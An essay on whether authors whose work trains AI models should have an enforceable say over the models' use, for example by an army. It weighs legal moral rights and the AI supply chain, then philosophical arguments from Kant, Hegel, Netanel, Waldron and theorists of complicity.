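# Should Creators Have an Enforceable Say over How AI Trained on Their Work Is Used?

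## Moral claims, moral rights and the path from a work to an AI system

Copyright gives the author of a book, photograph or song two sets of rights. WIPO's *Copyright*, an introduction from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, distinguishes economic rights, which let the owner earn money from the work, from moral rights, which protect the author's non-economic interests. A novelist who sells a book to a publisher usually hands over the economic rights. In many countries the novelist keeps the moral rights, and can still insist on a byline and object if the publisher distorts the text.

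Generative AI raises a problem that neither set of rights was designed to address. Companies train models that write text or make pictures on enormous collections of human work, often without asking, and other organisations then use those models for purposes ranging from customer service to intelligence analysis. An author may have no complaint about money or how the text was treated, and still not want to contribute to what the model does. Does the author have any say in that, and should a court enforce it? A company that builds a model faces a similar question when it objects to an army using the model.

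### Two meanings of "moral right"

In ethics, a moral right is one that a person has whether or not any law recognises it. Moral rights include natural rights, which people have simply by being human, according to Southern Methodist University's page *Understanding Rights in a Moral Context*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity* traces the phrase in copyright law to the French *droit moral* and applies it to certain noneconomic rights that are personal to an author. The legal scholar David Simon separates the two senses in the first footnote of *Copyright's Missing Personality* (2025).

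A *moral claim* is an ethical claim on how other people behave, whether or not a law supports it. A *moral right* is the legal protection of an author's personal connection to a work, and it exists only where a legal system grants it.

A creator can have a moral claim without a moral right recognised in law, and vice versa. *The Author Is Sovereign* (2025), a manifesto on copyright and AI, insists on "the author's right to be asked, acknowledged, and fairly compensated" before anyone trains on protected work. This is a moral claim, despite the word "right". Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, coded 40 laws, rulings and policy documents issued between 2019 and 2026 and found none that applies moral rights to training data. The manifesto may still be correct, since the lack of a statute is no argument against a moral claim and the existence of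 one would not prove it.

The translation only partly explains the confusion, because most defenders of the legal right justify it by a moral claim. Simon sets out their argument in four steps: a person has a personality; the author puts some of it into the work; this creates a special bond between the two; and moral rights protect the person by protecting the bond. On this account, the law enforces something that already existed, so it is easy to see why EIFL's *Moral Rights*, a short definition for librarians, describes the legal rights as "much closer to being 'natural' rights".

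Simon shows, though, that the rules came before the theory. They came from scattered court decisions in France and legislation in Prussia and Austria in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Scholars then looked for a theory to unify them, trying property and contract before turning to personality. He thinks the personality theory fails because nobody has explained what personality is or how it gets into a painting. The philosopher Hannah Carnegy-Arbuthnott is friendlier to the legal rights, but she also denies, in *In Defence of Honour?* (2023), that every legal system would have to protect them. Her reasons for them apply only once a society lets people own and sell creative works. If either of them is right, an author who has what the law calls a moral right still needs a good deal of further argument to show that they have a moral claim.

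### The rights themselves

Economic rights cover copying, performing, recording, broadcasting, translating and adapting a work. The owner can sell them, license them or refuse to do either.

The two central moral rights are attribution and integrity. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, recognises both. The *attribution right* is the right to be named as the author. In many systems, the author can also choose to publish under a pseudonym or anonymously. The *integrity right* is the right to object to treatment of the work that harms the author's honour or reputation.

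French law adds two more moral rights. Its Intellectual Property Code (2006 English version, hosted by WIPO) gives the author alone the right of *disclosure*, which is the right to decide whether and how the work first reaches the public. It also gives a right of *withdrawal*, which lets an author take a work back from a publisher even after publication. The author must first compensate the publisher for any loss, and an author who later decides to publish the work again must offer it to the same publisher on the original terms. The code also makes the author's right to respect for name and work perpetual and inalienable, so the author cannot sell it.

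The United States, by contrast, joined the Berne Convention in 1989 but, as *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, has no comprehensive federal law on moral rights and relies on a patchwork of statutes and industry customs. Bills now in Congress would give artists some control over attribution and integrity against AI imitation. In *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, Bambauer and Woods (2026) expect these bills to fail because American intellectual property law has long been hostile to such rights.

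None of these rights expressly lets an author choose what a work is used for. The integrity right comes closest, because an author might argue that an *objectionable use*, one that offends because of its purpose or setting, harms their reputation even if the work is unchanged. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the country and the court.

### From a short story to a deployed system

Suppose a novelist posts a short story on a personal website. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) divide the route from such a work to an AI product into eight stages, which they call the generative-AI supply chain. Four steps matter here.

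The first step is copying. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, copies the story. The developer or a separate body then filters the pages and compiles them into a training dataset. The novelist's name can disappear at this step, since files often lose the data that identifies their author when they are moved.

The next step is training, which adjusts a language model's *weights*, the very long list of numbers that makes up the model. The training algorithm has the model predict the next word of the story, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It does the same for millions of other texts. Nobody could read the story in the weights, but the model may retain some of it through *memorisation*, the storing of a training text in a form that the model can reproduce closely. Courts have not settled what this means in law. Kochetkov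 contrasts *GEMA v. OpenAI*, where the court held that a model's weights reproduced song lyrics it had memorised, with *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, where the court held that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy.

After training, the developer releases the model, either by publishing the weights for anyone to download or by keeping them on its own servers and selling access. Before or after release, somebody may also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of material for a particular job. Lee and colleagues point out that whoever does this need not be the organisation that first trained the model.

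Last, a *deployer*, perhaps a company or an army, builds the model into a working system and puts it to use. The novelist now lacks the facts needed to object, which are split between the developer and the deployer. The developer can find out which works went into the dataset but, if the weights are public, may not know who is running the model. The deployer knows what the system is doing but probably could not name any work used to train it. In a survey for the British government's impact assessment on AI and copyright, which Kochetkov cites, 22% of artists reported that their work had gone into AI training and 63% were unsure.

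### Where a creator might object

The novelist could object to the *training* because nobody asked permission, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Economic rights are the natural tool for this complaint because they include the right to make copies. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, a law firm's summary, reports the Office's view that collecting data, curating it, training on it and generating output all involve the owner's exclusive rights, though this does not by itself make them infringement. The European Union has a *mining exception*, which lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. American courts decide case by case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was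 not.

Attribution and integrity rights are easier to apply when the objection is to the *output*. If a user asks for the story and the system returns a garbled version under the novelist's name, or credits the novelist with something they never wrote, a judge can compare the output with the original. These rights are harder to apply to imitation. Bambauer and Woods discuss "Heart On My Sleeve", a song whose pseudonymous producer used AI voice filters to imitate Drake and The Weeknd. Universal Music Group complained about lost compensation, but Bambauer and Woods also see an ethical objection to being associated with a song that neither artist made. The track didn't alter either artist's existing work, so an integrity claim would have had little basis.

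The remaining objection, and the main concern from here on, is to the purpose the model serves. The novelist might have licensed the story willingly, and the model might never repeat a line of it, but the novelist is a pacifist and objects that an army now uses the model to help choose targets. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The Forgotten Moral Rights in the Age of AI* (2022) gives a more everyday example. You upload a photograph of a friend to Facebook, the police use the face-recognition company Clearview AI to monitor an illegal protest, and your friend is among those they arrest. The question is whether you can claim that the police used your photograph in a context that damages your honour. Nobody has altered the photograph or sold copies of it, but you object to what it helped the police do.

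I find no easier version of this objection to substitute for it.

### Five forms a claim could take

If the novelist has a claim that the law ought to enforce, it could take several forms. In order of how much control they give over the use, from most to least, they are:

1. A veto over a use. The creator can forbid a particular use, and a court will stop it.
2. Removal from future training. The creator can keep a work out of the next model, though not out of models that already exist.
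3. Payment. The use goes ahead and the creator receives money for it.
4. A public disclaimer. Whoever is responsible for the use must state publicly that the creator has no part in it.
5. A right to be told. The creator can find out that a developer trained on the work, or what the resulting model is doing.

Only a veto fully answers a creator's objection to the purpose an AI system is used for, but it is also the option that worries people most. EFF, the American digital-rights group, opposes a new integrity right in the United States because it thinks later artists and users should be free to rework existing material without a veto from the original author. The problem is greater with an AI model, because every creator whose work was used in training would hold a veto over the same weights.

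The European Union's opt-out offers a limited form of removal that applies only to future training. Kochetkov describes a French competition case in which publishers who wanted to stay out of Google's AI training had to block Google's crawler altogether. Google stated in that case that it could not remove sites from the models concerned once it had used them. The British government's report on copyright and AI says that small creators are the least likely to use an opt-out.

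Payment has gone furthest in practice. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* settled their claim over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the European Parliament's rapporteur on AI and copyright has urged a flat fee of 5 to 7% of developers' global turnover for past training. But payment addresses objections to training much better than objections to what the AI is used for. A pacifist may well think a cheque from a weapons project makes things worse. The money also often goes to a publisher, label or studio, because many working authors have transferred their copyright.

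British law already provides for disclaimers. Under the provision headed *Remedies for infringement of moral rights*, a court can prohibit a derogatory treatment of a work unless someone makes a disclaimer, in terms the court approves, that dissociates the author from it. This remedy suits a director whose name is on a mutilated film better than it suits the novelist. Hardly anyone associates an army's software with one short story, and people might first learn of the connection from the disclaimer.

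The other four rights are hard to use without a right to be told. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California requires summaries of datasets. Two bills pending in the US Congress would cover individual works. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records, and the CLEAR Act would require a notice for each work. All four measures concern what went into the model, and none would tell the novelist who is using the model or for what.

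### Contributors and developers

One of the two kinds of claimant in these disputes is the *contributor*, anyone whose work is in a model's training data, whether or not they agreed to it. Contributors are numerous and mostly anonymous, and each supplies a tiny share of the data. They have no contract with the deployer and usually none with the developer. In countries such as France, they have a recognised moral right in their own work, though it may not extend to how a model trained on that work is used.

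A *developer*, the organisation that trains the model, has almost the opposite problem. It knows what it made and can often see who is using it. It can refuse to sell, or add a *use restriction*, a term that forbids particular uses, to its contract. But its moral rights are doubtful, because the tradition behind those rights protects a human author's personality and a developer is normally a company. So it relies on bargaining power, which has limits when the customer is a government. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its leverage and is nearly as far removed from the eventual use as the novelist.

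A developer that trained on other people's work without asking is in a somewhat awkward position if it then demands a say over what the army does with the resulting system, because those people could use the same principle against it.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can show whether the novelist has a moral claim and how much it weighs against other people's interests, but it cannot show that any court will enforce the claim. Treaties and statutes define which moral rights exist and who holds them, but most were written with books and paintings in mind. Court rulings show how judges apply those laws to disputes over offensive uses. Most of these rulings concern a recognisable work in an unwelcome setting, so applying them to a trained model requires an argument by analogy.

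Technical measurement can help establish how much one work changes what a model does. If it changes almost nothing, some people will conclude that the contributor has no claim, but that conclusion also needs a moral premise, which no measurement can supply. Surveys can establish what creators want, though wanting control does not entitle anyone to it, and experiments can test whether a use harms creators. Licences show which restrictions people are prepared to write and accept. Recorded disputes between developers and armed forces show what happens to such restrictions when a powerful customer refuses them, but there have been few of these disputes, and each depended on its own contract and politics.

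## Philosophical arguments for and against an author's say over a work's use

The pacifist novelist who objects to what an army does with a story needs an argument that authorship places a duty on other people. Philosophers and lawyers have offered such arguments since the 1780s, mostly to explain why nobody should reprint a book without permission or mutilate a painting. Few of them had the novelist's complaint in mind, so this section uses three invented cases to test how far each argument extends.

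- The cut ending. A publisher drops the last chapter of an anti-war novel, so that it now reads as a celebration of war, and sells it under the novelist's name.
- The recruiting poster. An army prints a stirring paragraph from the novel on a poster, word for word and with the novelist's name.
- The codebook. An army buys copies of the novel in a shop and uses them as the key to a cipher, in which each number in a message stands for the position of a word on a page. Nobody reads the story, and nobody outside the army knows.

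The poster and the codebook both leave the novelist's text unchanged, so the objection in each case is to how the text is used. In the codebook case, the novelist can object only to what the book helps the army do.

### A book as its author's speech

In 1785 German printers were reissuing other publishers' books without paying anybody, and they could say in their defence that they had bought a copy and might do as they liked with it. Kant, in *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, conceded more to them than one might expect. He thought it useless to rely on the author's property in the thoughts, since authors keep their thoughts however many copies circulate, and since hardly any buyer would agree to terms limiting the use of a copy. His own argument depends on what kind of thing a book is:

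1. In a book the author speaks to the public, and whoever prints it delivers that speech in the author's name.
2. To speak in another person's name is to make that person answerable for the words.
3. Owning an object never gives the owner a right to make another person answer for something.
4. So owning a copy gives nobody the right to publish the book. Only an agreement with the author can do that.

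The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Someone who buys a chair can stop other people from sitting in it, but the purchase doesn't oblige the carpenter to speak in public. On Kant's view, printing a book imposes a similar obligation on the author, because it commits the author to words before the public.

In Kant's account, the reprinter wrongs the publisher rather than the author. Kant supposes that the author has handed over all dealings with the public to the publisher, who may pass them on to someone else. If the army had no permission to print the paragraph on its recruiting poster, it did wrong whatever the poster's purpose, and a poster for a peace march would be just as wrong. If the publisher held the rights and sold the army permission, Kant's account gives the novelist very little ground to object.

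Kant is firmer about the cut ending. When a publisher issues a dead author's work in mutilated or falsified form, he thinks the public may compel the publisher to do better. The claim against distortion therefore belongs to readers rather than the author. It does not prevent anyone from translating a book, or from abridging or reworking it into something substantially new, provided the new version does not go out under the first author's name.

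Kant's argument doesn't apply to the codebook. He says the owner of a copy may burn it in front of the author, and that people need no one's consent for what they can do with a thing in their own name. The army's clerks aren't speaking to anyone on the novelist's behalf, and the novelist isn't responsible for what they send. The care the novelist took in choosing the words doesn't change this, because Kant didn't think care and skill gave a creator the right to refuse. He thought anyone could copy drawings and plaster casts and sell the copies, because he took artworks to be things that exist by themselves, whereas a book is an act of its author.

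That exemption for pictures is hard to accept, since painters also address the public. The legal theorist Abraham Drassinower drops it in *What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015). He argues that any work of authorship is an act of communication, and that publishing it without permission forces the author to speak, which is wrong even when the author loses nothing by it. On this view the person wronged is the author, rather than the publisher as in Kant, which explains why a diarist has a complaint against someone who prints the diary and gives the copies away.

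Drassinower counts more things as works than Kant did, but his view of which uses wrong an author is much the same. On his account, copying wrongs an author when the copier uses the work as a work, by communicating it. A clerk who looks up the fourth word on page 90 isn't communicating the book. The novelist could still object that the army has made the book *help*, but that is a different grievance, and it needs premises about complicity that neither Kant nor Drassinower supplies.

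### The work as part of the person

Hegel's theory of property looks more promising for the novelist, because it does not require an audience. Hughes (1988), in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property*, applies the theory to creative works, roughly as follows:

1. People become free by giving their will some existence in the world outside them.
2. They do so by occupying things, for instance by seizing, shaping or marking them.
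3. A poem or a painting is an especially clear case of a thing that somebody's will has shaped.
4. Respect for the person therefore includes respect for that person's control over the work.

A person's will can occupy a thing without any labour. Hughes keeps a rock from a Corsican beach on his shelf because it reminds him of days he spent there, and he thinks his will occupies it although he has done nothing to it. On this theory, the army's use of the novel as a codebook begins to look wrong, because if the novel is in some sense part of the novelist, the army is using part of the novelist.

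One difficulty is that almost anyone can claim this sort of bond with almost anything. Hughes observes that a theory that justifies Virginia Woolf's claim to a room of her own also justifies Louis XIV's claim to the 2,697 rooms of Versailles. The legal philosopher Margaret Radin had tried to set a limit in *Property and Personhood* (1982) by separating personal property from fungible property, which its owner would readily exchange for its value in money. Her example is a wedding ring. If one is stolen, insurance money makes good a jeweller's loss, but not the loss of someone who has worn the ring for years.

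The ring example is a problem for authors' claims, because the wearer has the bond with the ring and the goldsmith who made it does not. Hughes quotes Radin's remark that the theory concerns where a thing ends up, not how it started out. By that standard, a reader who has lived with a novel for forty years might have as good a claim to it as its author, and an author who has forgotten writing it might have no claim at all.

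Selling raises a further difficulty. If owners control a thing because it expresses who they are, their willingness to sell it suggests that it no longer does, so they lose their reason for deciding its future. Hughes calls this the paradox of alienation. He applies it to a farmer who sells a farm on condition that nobody cuts down the woods in its corner, which is very close to a use restriction on a creative work. He finds such conditions harder to defend on grounds of personality than an outright sale, because the condition stays fixed even if the farmer's wishes change, and the new owner loses the chance to make the place their own.

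Hughes thinks authors can avoid the paradox when they sell only copies, because they keep the novel itself. As Simon summarises him, this requires that the public can identify the creator and that nobody changes the work in ways the creator did not approve. These conditions roughly match the rights of attribution and integrity. Neither concerns what a buyer does with an unaltered copy.

Hughes does consider a harder case, saying that even an artist who has given up an image completely may still identify with it enough to oppose its use as a symbol by a fringe political or religious group. Artists surely do feel this way, but Hughes doesn't show why the feeling puts a duty on the group. Simon's complaint that personality theorists in general weigh the author's investment and leave out everyone else's applies here with some force, since a person who reworks or adopts an image may have put just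 as much of themselves into it.

The legal scholar Roberta Kwall gives the fullest American defence of the rights in *The Soul of Creativity* (2009), which draws on the creation stories in Genesis to describe the inner drive that leads people to make things. Her proposal is fairly modest given those premises. She argues that authors should get credit and be able to object to versions that misrepresent their meaning, and that a disclaimer will often meet the objection. A disclaimer would repair much of the damage done by the cut ending, but in the codebook case there is no misrepresentation for it to correct.

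### Autonomy after the sale

Kant let authors sign away the business of publishing. The legal scholar Neil Netanel also starts from Kant, but he argues in *Copyright Alienability Restrictions and the Enhancement of Author Autonomy* (1993) that authors should keep some control whatever they have signed. His reasoning comes to this:

1. People govern their own lives partly through what they express, which is how they present themselves to others and come to understand themselves.
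2. Expression does this only when it is authentic, which means that the speaker freely chose it.
3. A published work continues to express its author after the author has sold it.
4. So authors should keep a measure of control that no contract can take away.

The obvious objection is that such a rule takes a choice away from authors in the name of their freedom. A novelist with debts might prefer to sell the veto. Simon lists several replies from Netanel: authors bargain from a weak position, a market in personality would diminish people, authors need protection against their own short-sighted decisions, and the community has values of its own at stake. The first is the most convincing, since many authors have little choice about the contract a publisher sends them. The others assume that lawmakers know better than the author, which is an uncomfortable assumption for a theory of autonomy.

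A deeper problem is that the appeal to autonomy supports the other side equally well, as the philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out in *From Authors to Copiers* (1993). Parodists also shape their lives through what they say, and an author's veto stops them from saying it. Waldron calls the result an impasse.

Waldron borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Autonomy requires free choice about the things that shape a life, such as whom to live with and whether to have children, but not about which way traffic runs on a one-way street. What appears in public under the novelist's name plausibly belongs with the things that shape a life, while how strangers use their own copies in private seems much closer to the direction of traffic.

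The novelist might object that, for a committed pacifist, keeping out of war is the sort of choice that shapes a life. This is the strongest form of the autonomy argument here, but pacifism is a commitment about one's own conduct, and in the codebook case the army is the one acting. Netanel's third premise doesn't help the novelist either, because a novel used as a table of numbered words expresses nothing to anyone.

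### Are artists the best guardians of their work?

Adler (2009), in *Against Moral Rights*, argues that the integrity right endangers the art it exists to protect. She reasons that changing or even destroying a work can itself be a valuable artistic act, and that artists are not reliably the best guardians of what their works mean. If both premises are true, giving artists a veto will deprive the public of some good art and will not reliably protect the meaning of what remains.

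In 2003 the British artists Jake and Dinos Chapman exhibited a set of Goya's *Disasters of War* etchings on which they had painted clown and puppy heads over the victims' faces. Many people hated it, and some thought it a serious work about war. Under a perpetual moral right like the French one, somebody could object on Goya's behalf. Defenders of moral rights can point to Robert Rauschenberg's *Erased de Kooning Drawing* (1953). Rauschenberg asked Willem de Kooning for a drawing to erase, and de Kooning gave him one. A rule requiring consent would not have stopped that work, but it would stop many others, because few targets of satire are both alive and as generous as de Kooning was.

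Hughes is sympathetic to authors, but one of his observations supports the doubt about guardianship. He notes that an author's attachment to a work changes, and that by 1986 Jorge Luis Borges may no longer have seen himself in what he wrote in 1956. If Borges would have given different answers in those two years about some use of a story, it isn't clear why the later answer should prevail.

Adler argues against the power to prevent changes to artworks, and neither the poster nor the codebook changes a work. Her second premise still applies to the poster, because if novelists are not privileged judges of what a paragraph means, they are not privileged judges of where people should read it either. The premise doesn't apply to the codebook, where meaning plays no part.

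### The audience's share in the meaning

A more radical version of this thought denies that a work's meaning ever belonged to its author. Its slogan comes from the title of Roland Barthes's 1967 essay *The Death of the Author*. Waldron describes the view, with some irony, as holding that ideas, words and images circulate in a kind of maelstrom, and that people call a striking combination of them a work when it holds still long enough to attract attention. On this view, readers in effect rewrite *Hamlet* each time they read it, and nobody can distort the author's meaning because the work has no fixed meaning.

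Even Hegel allowed that the purpose of a product of the mind is for other people to understand it and make it their own. But it doesn't follow that authors should have no say over how their work is used. Readers may well decide what the novel means and still be wrong about who wrote the version they are reading. Someone who buys the novel with its ending cut believes that the novelist wrote a book in praise of war, and that belief is false on any theory of interpretation.

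Waldron finds two further weaknesses in the argument that there are no authors. People who make it usually go on to claim freedom of expression for those who copy, but that claim depends on the idea of a self that they have just rejected. The argument also doesn't undermine economic defences of copyright, which assume only that creators respond to prices, not that they are geniuses.

The theory also supports the novelist's description of the harm, a consequence its defenders may not welcome. If audiences make meaning out of whatever surrounds a text, then the recruiting poster does change what the paragraph means, as the novelist complained, even though every word is in place. But the theory denies the novelist any special authority to prevent this.

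### Duties on other people

Waldron's own objection, which does not depend on any theory of meaning, starts from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's point that a right to exclude other people is also a duty on them to keep out. Arguments for authors' rights tend to focus on how the right benefits the author, but Waldron focuses on the people who bear the duty and can therefore demand reasons for it.

He then asks whether people who use a work take any freedom from its author. Only one person can eat an apple, and only one at a time can type on a desktop computer, but any number can use the same passage of prose at once without leaving less of it for the author. The author may detest what they do with it. Waldron writes that he would prefer that nobody voted Republican in the next presidential election, but his own freedom is intact if millions do. The argument against a right over disliked uses is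 therefore that such a right restricts other people, and a restriction needs a better justification than someone else's preference. A use that the author merely dislikes frustrates a preference but leaves the author as free as before, so dislike alone cannot justify the right.

Authors can answer that the preference concerns their own work. Waldron replies that this assumes what they have to prove, since the dispute is over whether the work is theirs in the relevant sense. They may say instead that they lose money without a ban on copying. He agrees, but denies that being unable to make a profit is a loss of freedom. Nobody can get rich selling water in Scotland, where rain makes it plentiful, but the Scots have not taken away anyone's liberty by declining to create a monopoly on it.

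A third answer is that the army would have no novel without the novelist, so forbidding one use leaves it no worse off than if the novelist had never written. Waldron replies that people can suffer when others withhold things that would not otherwise exist. He imagines a dying man who has resigned himself to death. Someone then invents a cure but refuses it to him because of the man's politics. He is materially no worse off than before the invention, but the refusal makes his last months bitter. The example is much more persuasive about medicine than about codebooks, since the army can use a different book.

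Waldron concedes that most burdens in this area look light individually, but he thinks they are heavier than they look because copyright owners deliberately push their songs and characters into everybody's life. His main example is *Air Pirates*, an underground comic that Disney sued over because it drew Mickey and Minnie Mouse as promiscuous drug users. Disney had made Mickey part of the common vocabulary and could then control what people said with him. The uses that authors most dislike are often criticisms of them or of the world they portray, so a right against every disliked use would let the targets of satire decide which satire may appear.

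This part of the case is much weaker when the user is an army. Waldron is worried about the liberty of individuals, "plain folks trying to live their lives", and an army's convenience in enciphering messages is not that kind of liberty. The novelist's supporters might therefore propose a right that binds only armies and police forces, and Waldron would have little to say in defence of those it bound. But the justification would then come from what armies do rather than from authorship, and it would be hard to explain why novelists should hold such a right and mapmakers or taxpayers should not.

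Waldron makes one exception in authors' favor, for first publication. When *The Nation* printed parts of Gerald Ford's memoirs before his publisher could, it did, in his view, reduce Ford's freedom, because it took away his decision about where his words would first appear. Waldron sets moral rights aside in a footnote, but he suggests there that they may belong in much the same category. If so, the novelist's claim over the cut ending survives his objection.

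### Reputation, with and without money

Waldron wants to know what could justify the burden to those who carry it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann and his co-author Marina Santilli give an economic answer in *Authors' and Artists' Moral Rights* (1997), and it makes no mention of souls:

1. Buyers judge an artist's works together, as evidence of the same talent.
2. An owner who disfigures one painting can therefore lower the price of the artist's others, including those that belong to strangers.
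3. The owner has no reason to count that loss, and a contract between the artist and the first buyer does not bind later owners.
4. An integrity right that follows the painting from owner to owner lets the artist prevent the loss on behalf of everyone who has a stake.

Other collectors also benefit, so one could offer this reason to people who are not artists, but its force depends on the facts. Notoriety sometimes raises an artist's prices, and destroying a weak picture may make the good ones scarcer. Hansmann and Santilli can reply that in such cases the artist will gladly consent, perhaps for a fee. But that reply requires a right that artists can waive, which conflicts with Netanel's position and with the French rule that authors can never give the right up.

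The argument also fits paintings better than novels, because a slashed canvas is gone for good, while a bad edition of a novel leaves the good editions available. The poster might still reduce the novelist's sales if readers conclude that a writer they admired now works for the army. Experiments could test whether audiences draw that sort of conclusion. The codebook cannot affect prices while it stays secret. If it became public, readers who understood that the army had just bought copies in a shop would have no reason to think worse of the novelist's other books.

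Simon also appeals to reputation, but his argument does not depend on the author losing money. He first proposed that moral rights protect a social self, which a person builds up in dealings with others. The abstract of that proposal calls them limited "rights of impression management"; it is reproduced in *Moral Rights Another IP Abomination* (2026), from the anti-copyright campaigners at C4SIF. In his later article, he doubts how far even this argument will go, because defamation law requires a false statement of fact about a person, and someone who uses a work usually makes no statement about its author.

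Simon's example is Ozzy Osbourne, who refused Kanye West permission to sample his music because of West's antisemitism and publicly objected when West used a sample anyway. Simon says listeners who recognise the sample know that the sampled music is Osbourne's and that West's song is not. On his view, the use wrongs the author only if the audience mistakes the new message for the author's own. But Osbourne objected to being part of the song, whatever listeners believed, and a theory based on reputation does not cover that objection.

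### What each argument would let an author forbid

The three cases correspond to three increasingly broad claims: against distortion, against false association, and against any use the author dislikes.

| Argument | Cut ending (distortion) | Recruiting poster (association) | Codebook (any disliked use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book is its author's speech | Yes, while the novelist's name is on it | Yes, unless someone with the right to publish gave permission | No |
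| The work embodies the person | Yes | Perhaps, if the author still identifies with the work | Only if attachment is enough by itself |
| Authors need autonomy in expression | Yes, even after signing a contract | Yes, if the poster counts as the author's expression | No |
| Damage to one work lowers the value of others | Yes, if buyers notice | Yes, if buyers think worse of the author | No |
| Authors have a reputation to protect | Yes | Only if people take it for an endorsement | No |

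The defenders agree that authors should have a say over distortion of their work, and Waldron's exception for first publication suggests that a critic can accept some of this too. Adler would still resist it where the object is unique and the alteration is itself a work of art, but that objection doesn't protect a publisher who passes off a truncated novel as the novelist's own.

The defenders' arguments lead to different remedies for the poster. If the poster wrongs the novelist by making people falsely believe that the novelist supports the army, a disclaimer in small print is enough. If the wrong is making the novelist speak, a disclaimer doesn't help, because the army has still made the novelist address its recruits. An author who wants the poster taken down therefore needs Kant's or Drassinower's argument, not just the one from reputation. But those two arguments give the author no stronger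 objection to the army than to any other unauthorised printer.

All but one of the entries in the last column are refusals, and the exception has a serious drawback. If attachment alone is enough to give someone a say, then devoted readers, collectors and a singer who has performed a song for thirty years have one too, and they may all object to different things. The novelist could avoid this problem by arguing that the book's part in the army's work makes its author partly responsible for what the army does. In the codebook case, though, that argument would also apply to the papermaker and the bookseller.

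## Whether contributing to a model gives a say over what it does

In the codebook case the army used one identifiable novel. A language model that helps an army choose targets has learned from millions of works, including the pacifist novelist's short story. Nobody has cut the story's ending or printed it on a poster, so any say the novelist has over the model must come from having contributed to it. There are four main grounds for such a claim: that the novelist never agreed to this use, that the use makes the novelist party to a wrong, that the developer took the novelist's labour, or that the model ties the novelist's name to something the novelist rejects.

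### Consent

An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, argues that people who posted work online before generative AI was widely known could not have agreed to training, even tacitly, because they did not know it was possible. That is true, but publishing always exposes a work to uses its author did not foresee. A novelist probably never imagines a teacher setting the story as a translation exercise, but the teacher doesn't have to ask permission. The argument still needs a reason why training required permission.

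Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, bases creators' claim to a say on the norms of sharing. Artists who show their work expect other people to study it and borrow from it, and they mostly welcome this. No similar norm covers copying the same work in bulk to build an image generator, and Goetze thinks developers have to ask permission when no norm gives it. Goetze compares this to social media, where people post personal news for their friends and the platform uses it to target advertising.

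Norms change, however. Someone who posts a story in 2026 has heard of AI training, so a developer that ignored creators for long enough might establish the norm that excuses it. Explicit refusals help prevent this. According to *Don't train your model on my novel*, a sizeable minority of recent novels carry a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but they make it hard to claim that the author tacitly agreed. Artists who depend on a platform find it harder to refuse. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, points out that Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and that many artists cannot leave those sites without losing their audience.

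A right to refuse training would also give creators a say over use, because anyone who can refuse can also set conditions. A novelist who was entitled to withhold a story could license it for a medical model but not for a military one. But the novelist would have to agree those terms in advance, and the current tools for doing so are poor. Kochetkov (2025), in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, argues that even the widely used Creative Commons licences, which let authors share work on standard terms, do not deal adequately with AI training.

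### Complicity without knowledge

A pacifist novelist usually objects to more than not having been asked. They feel that the army has made them complicit in a killing.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Lawson 2011, *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*). He rejects the common assumption that people answer only for harms they made a difference to. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden. Peter Levine writes in a blog post, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, that 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew probably killed 35,000 civilians, and that 999 aircraft would have killed just as many. Each airman could truthfully say that he changed nothing, but Kutz still holds him accountable because he meant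 to do his part in what the group was doing.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013) set a less demanding standard for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise*. They hold that someone can be complicit in a project without joining it, just as a person who gives money to the Boy Scouts contributes to their project without joining the troop. They require only that the person contributes voluntarily, knowing that the act contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong. Culpable ignorance can stand in for knowledge.

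The novelist meets neither test, because they did not intend to help select targets and did not know the story would help anyone do so. It would also be harsh to blame someone who posted a story in 2015 for not knowing. Lawson would extend Kutz's principle, but only to people who *knowingly* participate. An unknowing contributor is therefore not complicit on any of these accounts, and the novelist who says "you have made me complicit" is mistaken.

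Suppose the novelist then finds out, and the developer cannot remove the story from the weights. Lepora and Goodin measure blame by four factors, which the blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* puts into a formula:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

In the formula, a contributor's blame (CB) depends on how responsible they are for contributing (RF), how bad the wrong is (BF), how much they contributed (CF), and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose (SP). Responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily and what they knew. Because RF multiplies both terms of the formula, a person with no responsibility gets no blame, however terrible the wrong. In the post's example, a bank teller under coercion is complicit in a robbery but not blameworthy. A novelist who cannot get a story back out of a model has even less to answer for.

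Unwilling contributors might still have a complaint, even if they bear no guilt. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and drives it to a robbery, you are not an accomplice, but you would probably be angrier than if the neighbour had driven it to a hospital. Your complaint depends on the car being yours, though. If the neighbour had instead robbed a bank after hearing you joke about its weak locks, you might be horrified, but it is hard to see what you could demand. A wrongful purpose seems to make an existing claim more serious but not to create a new one.

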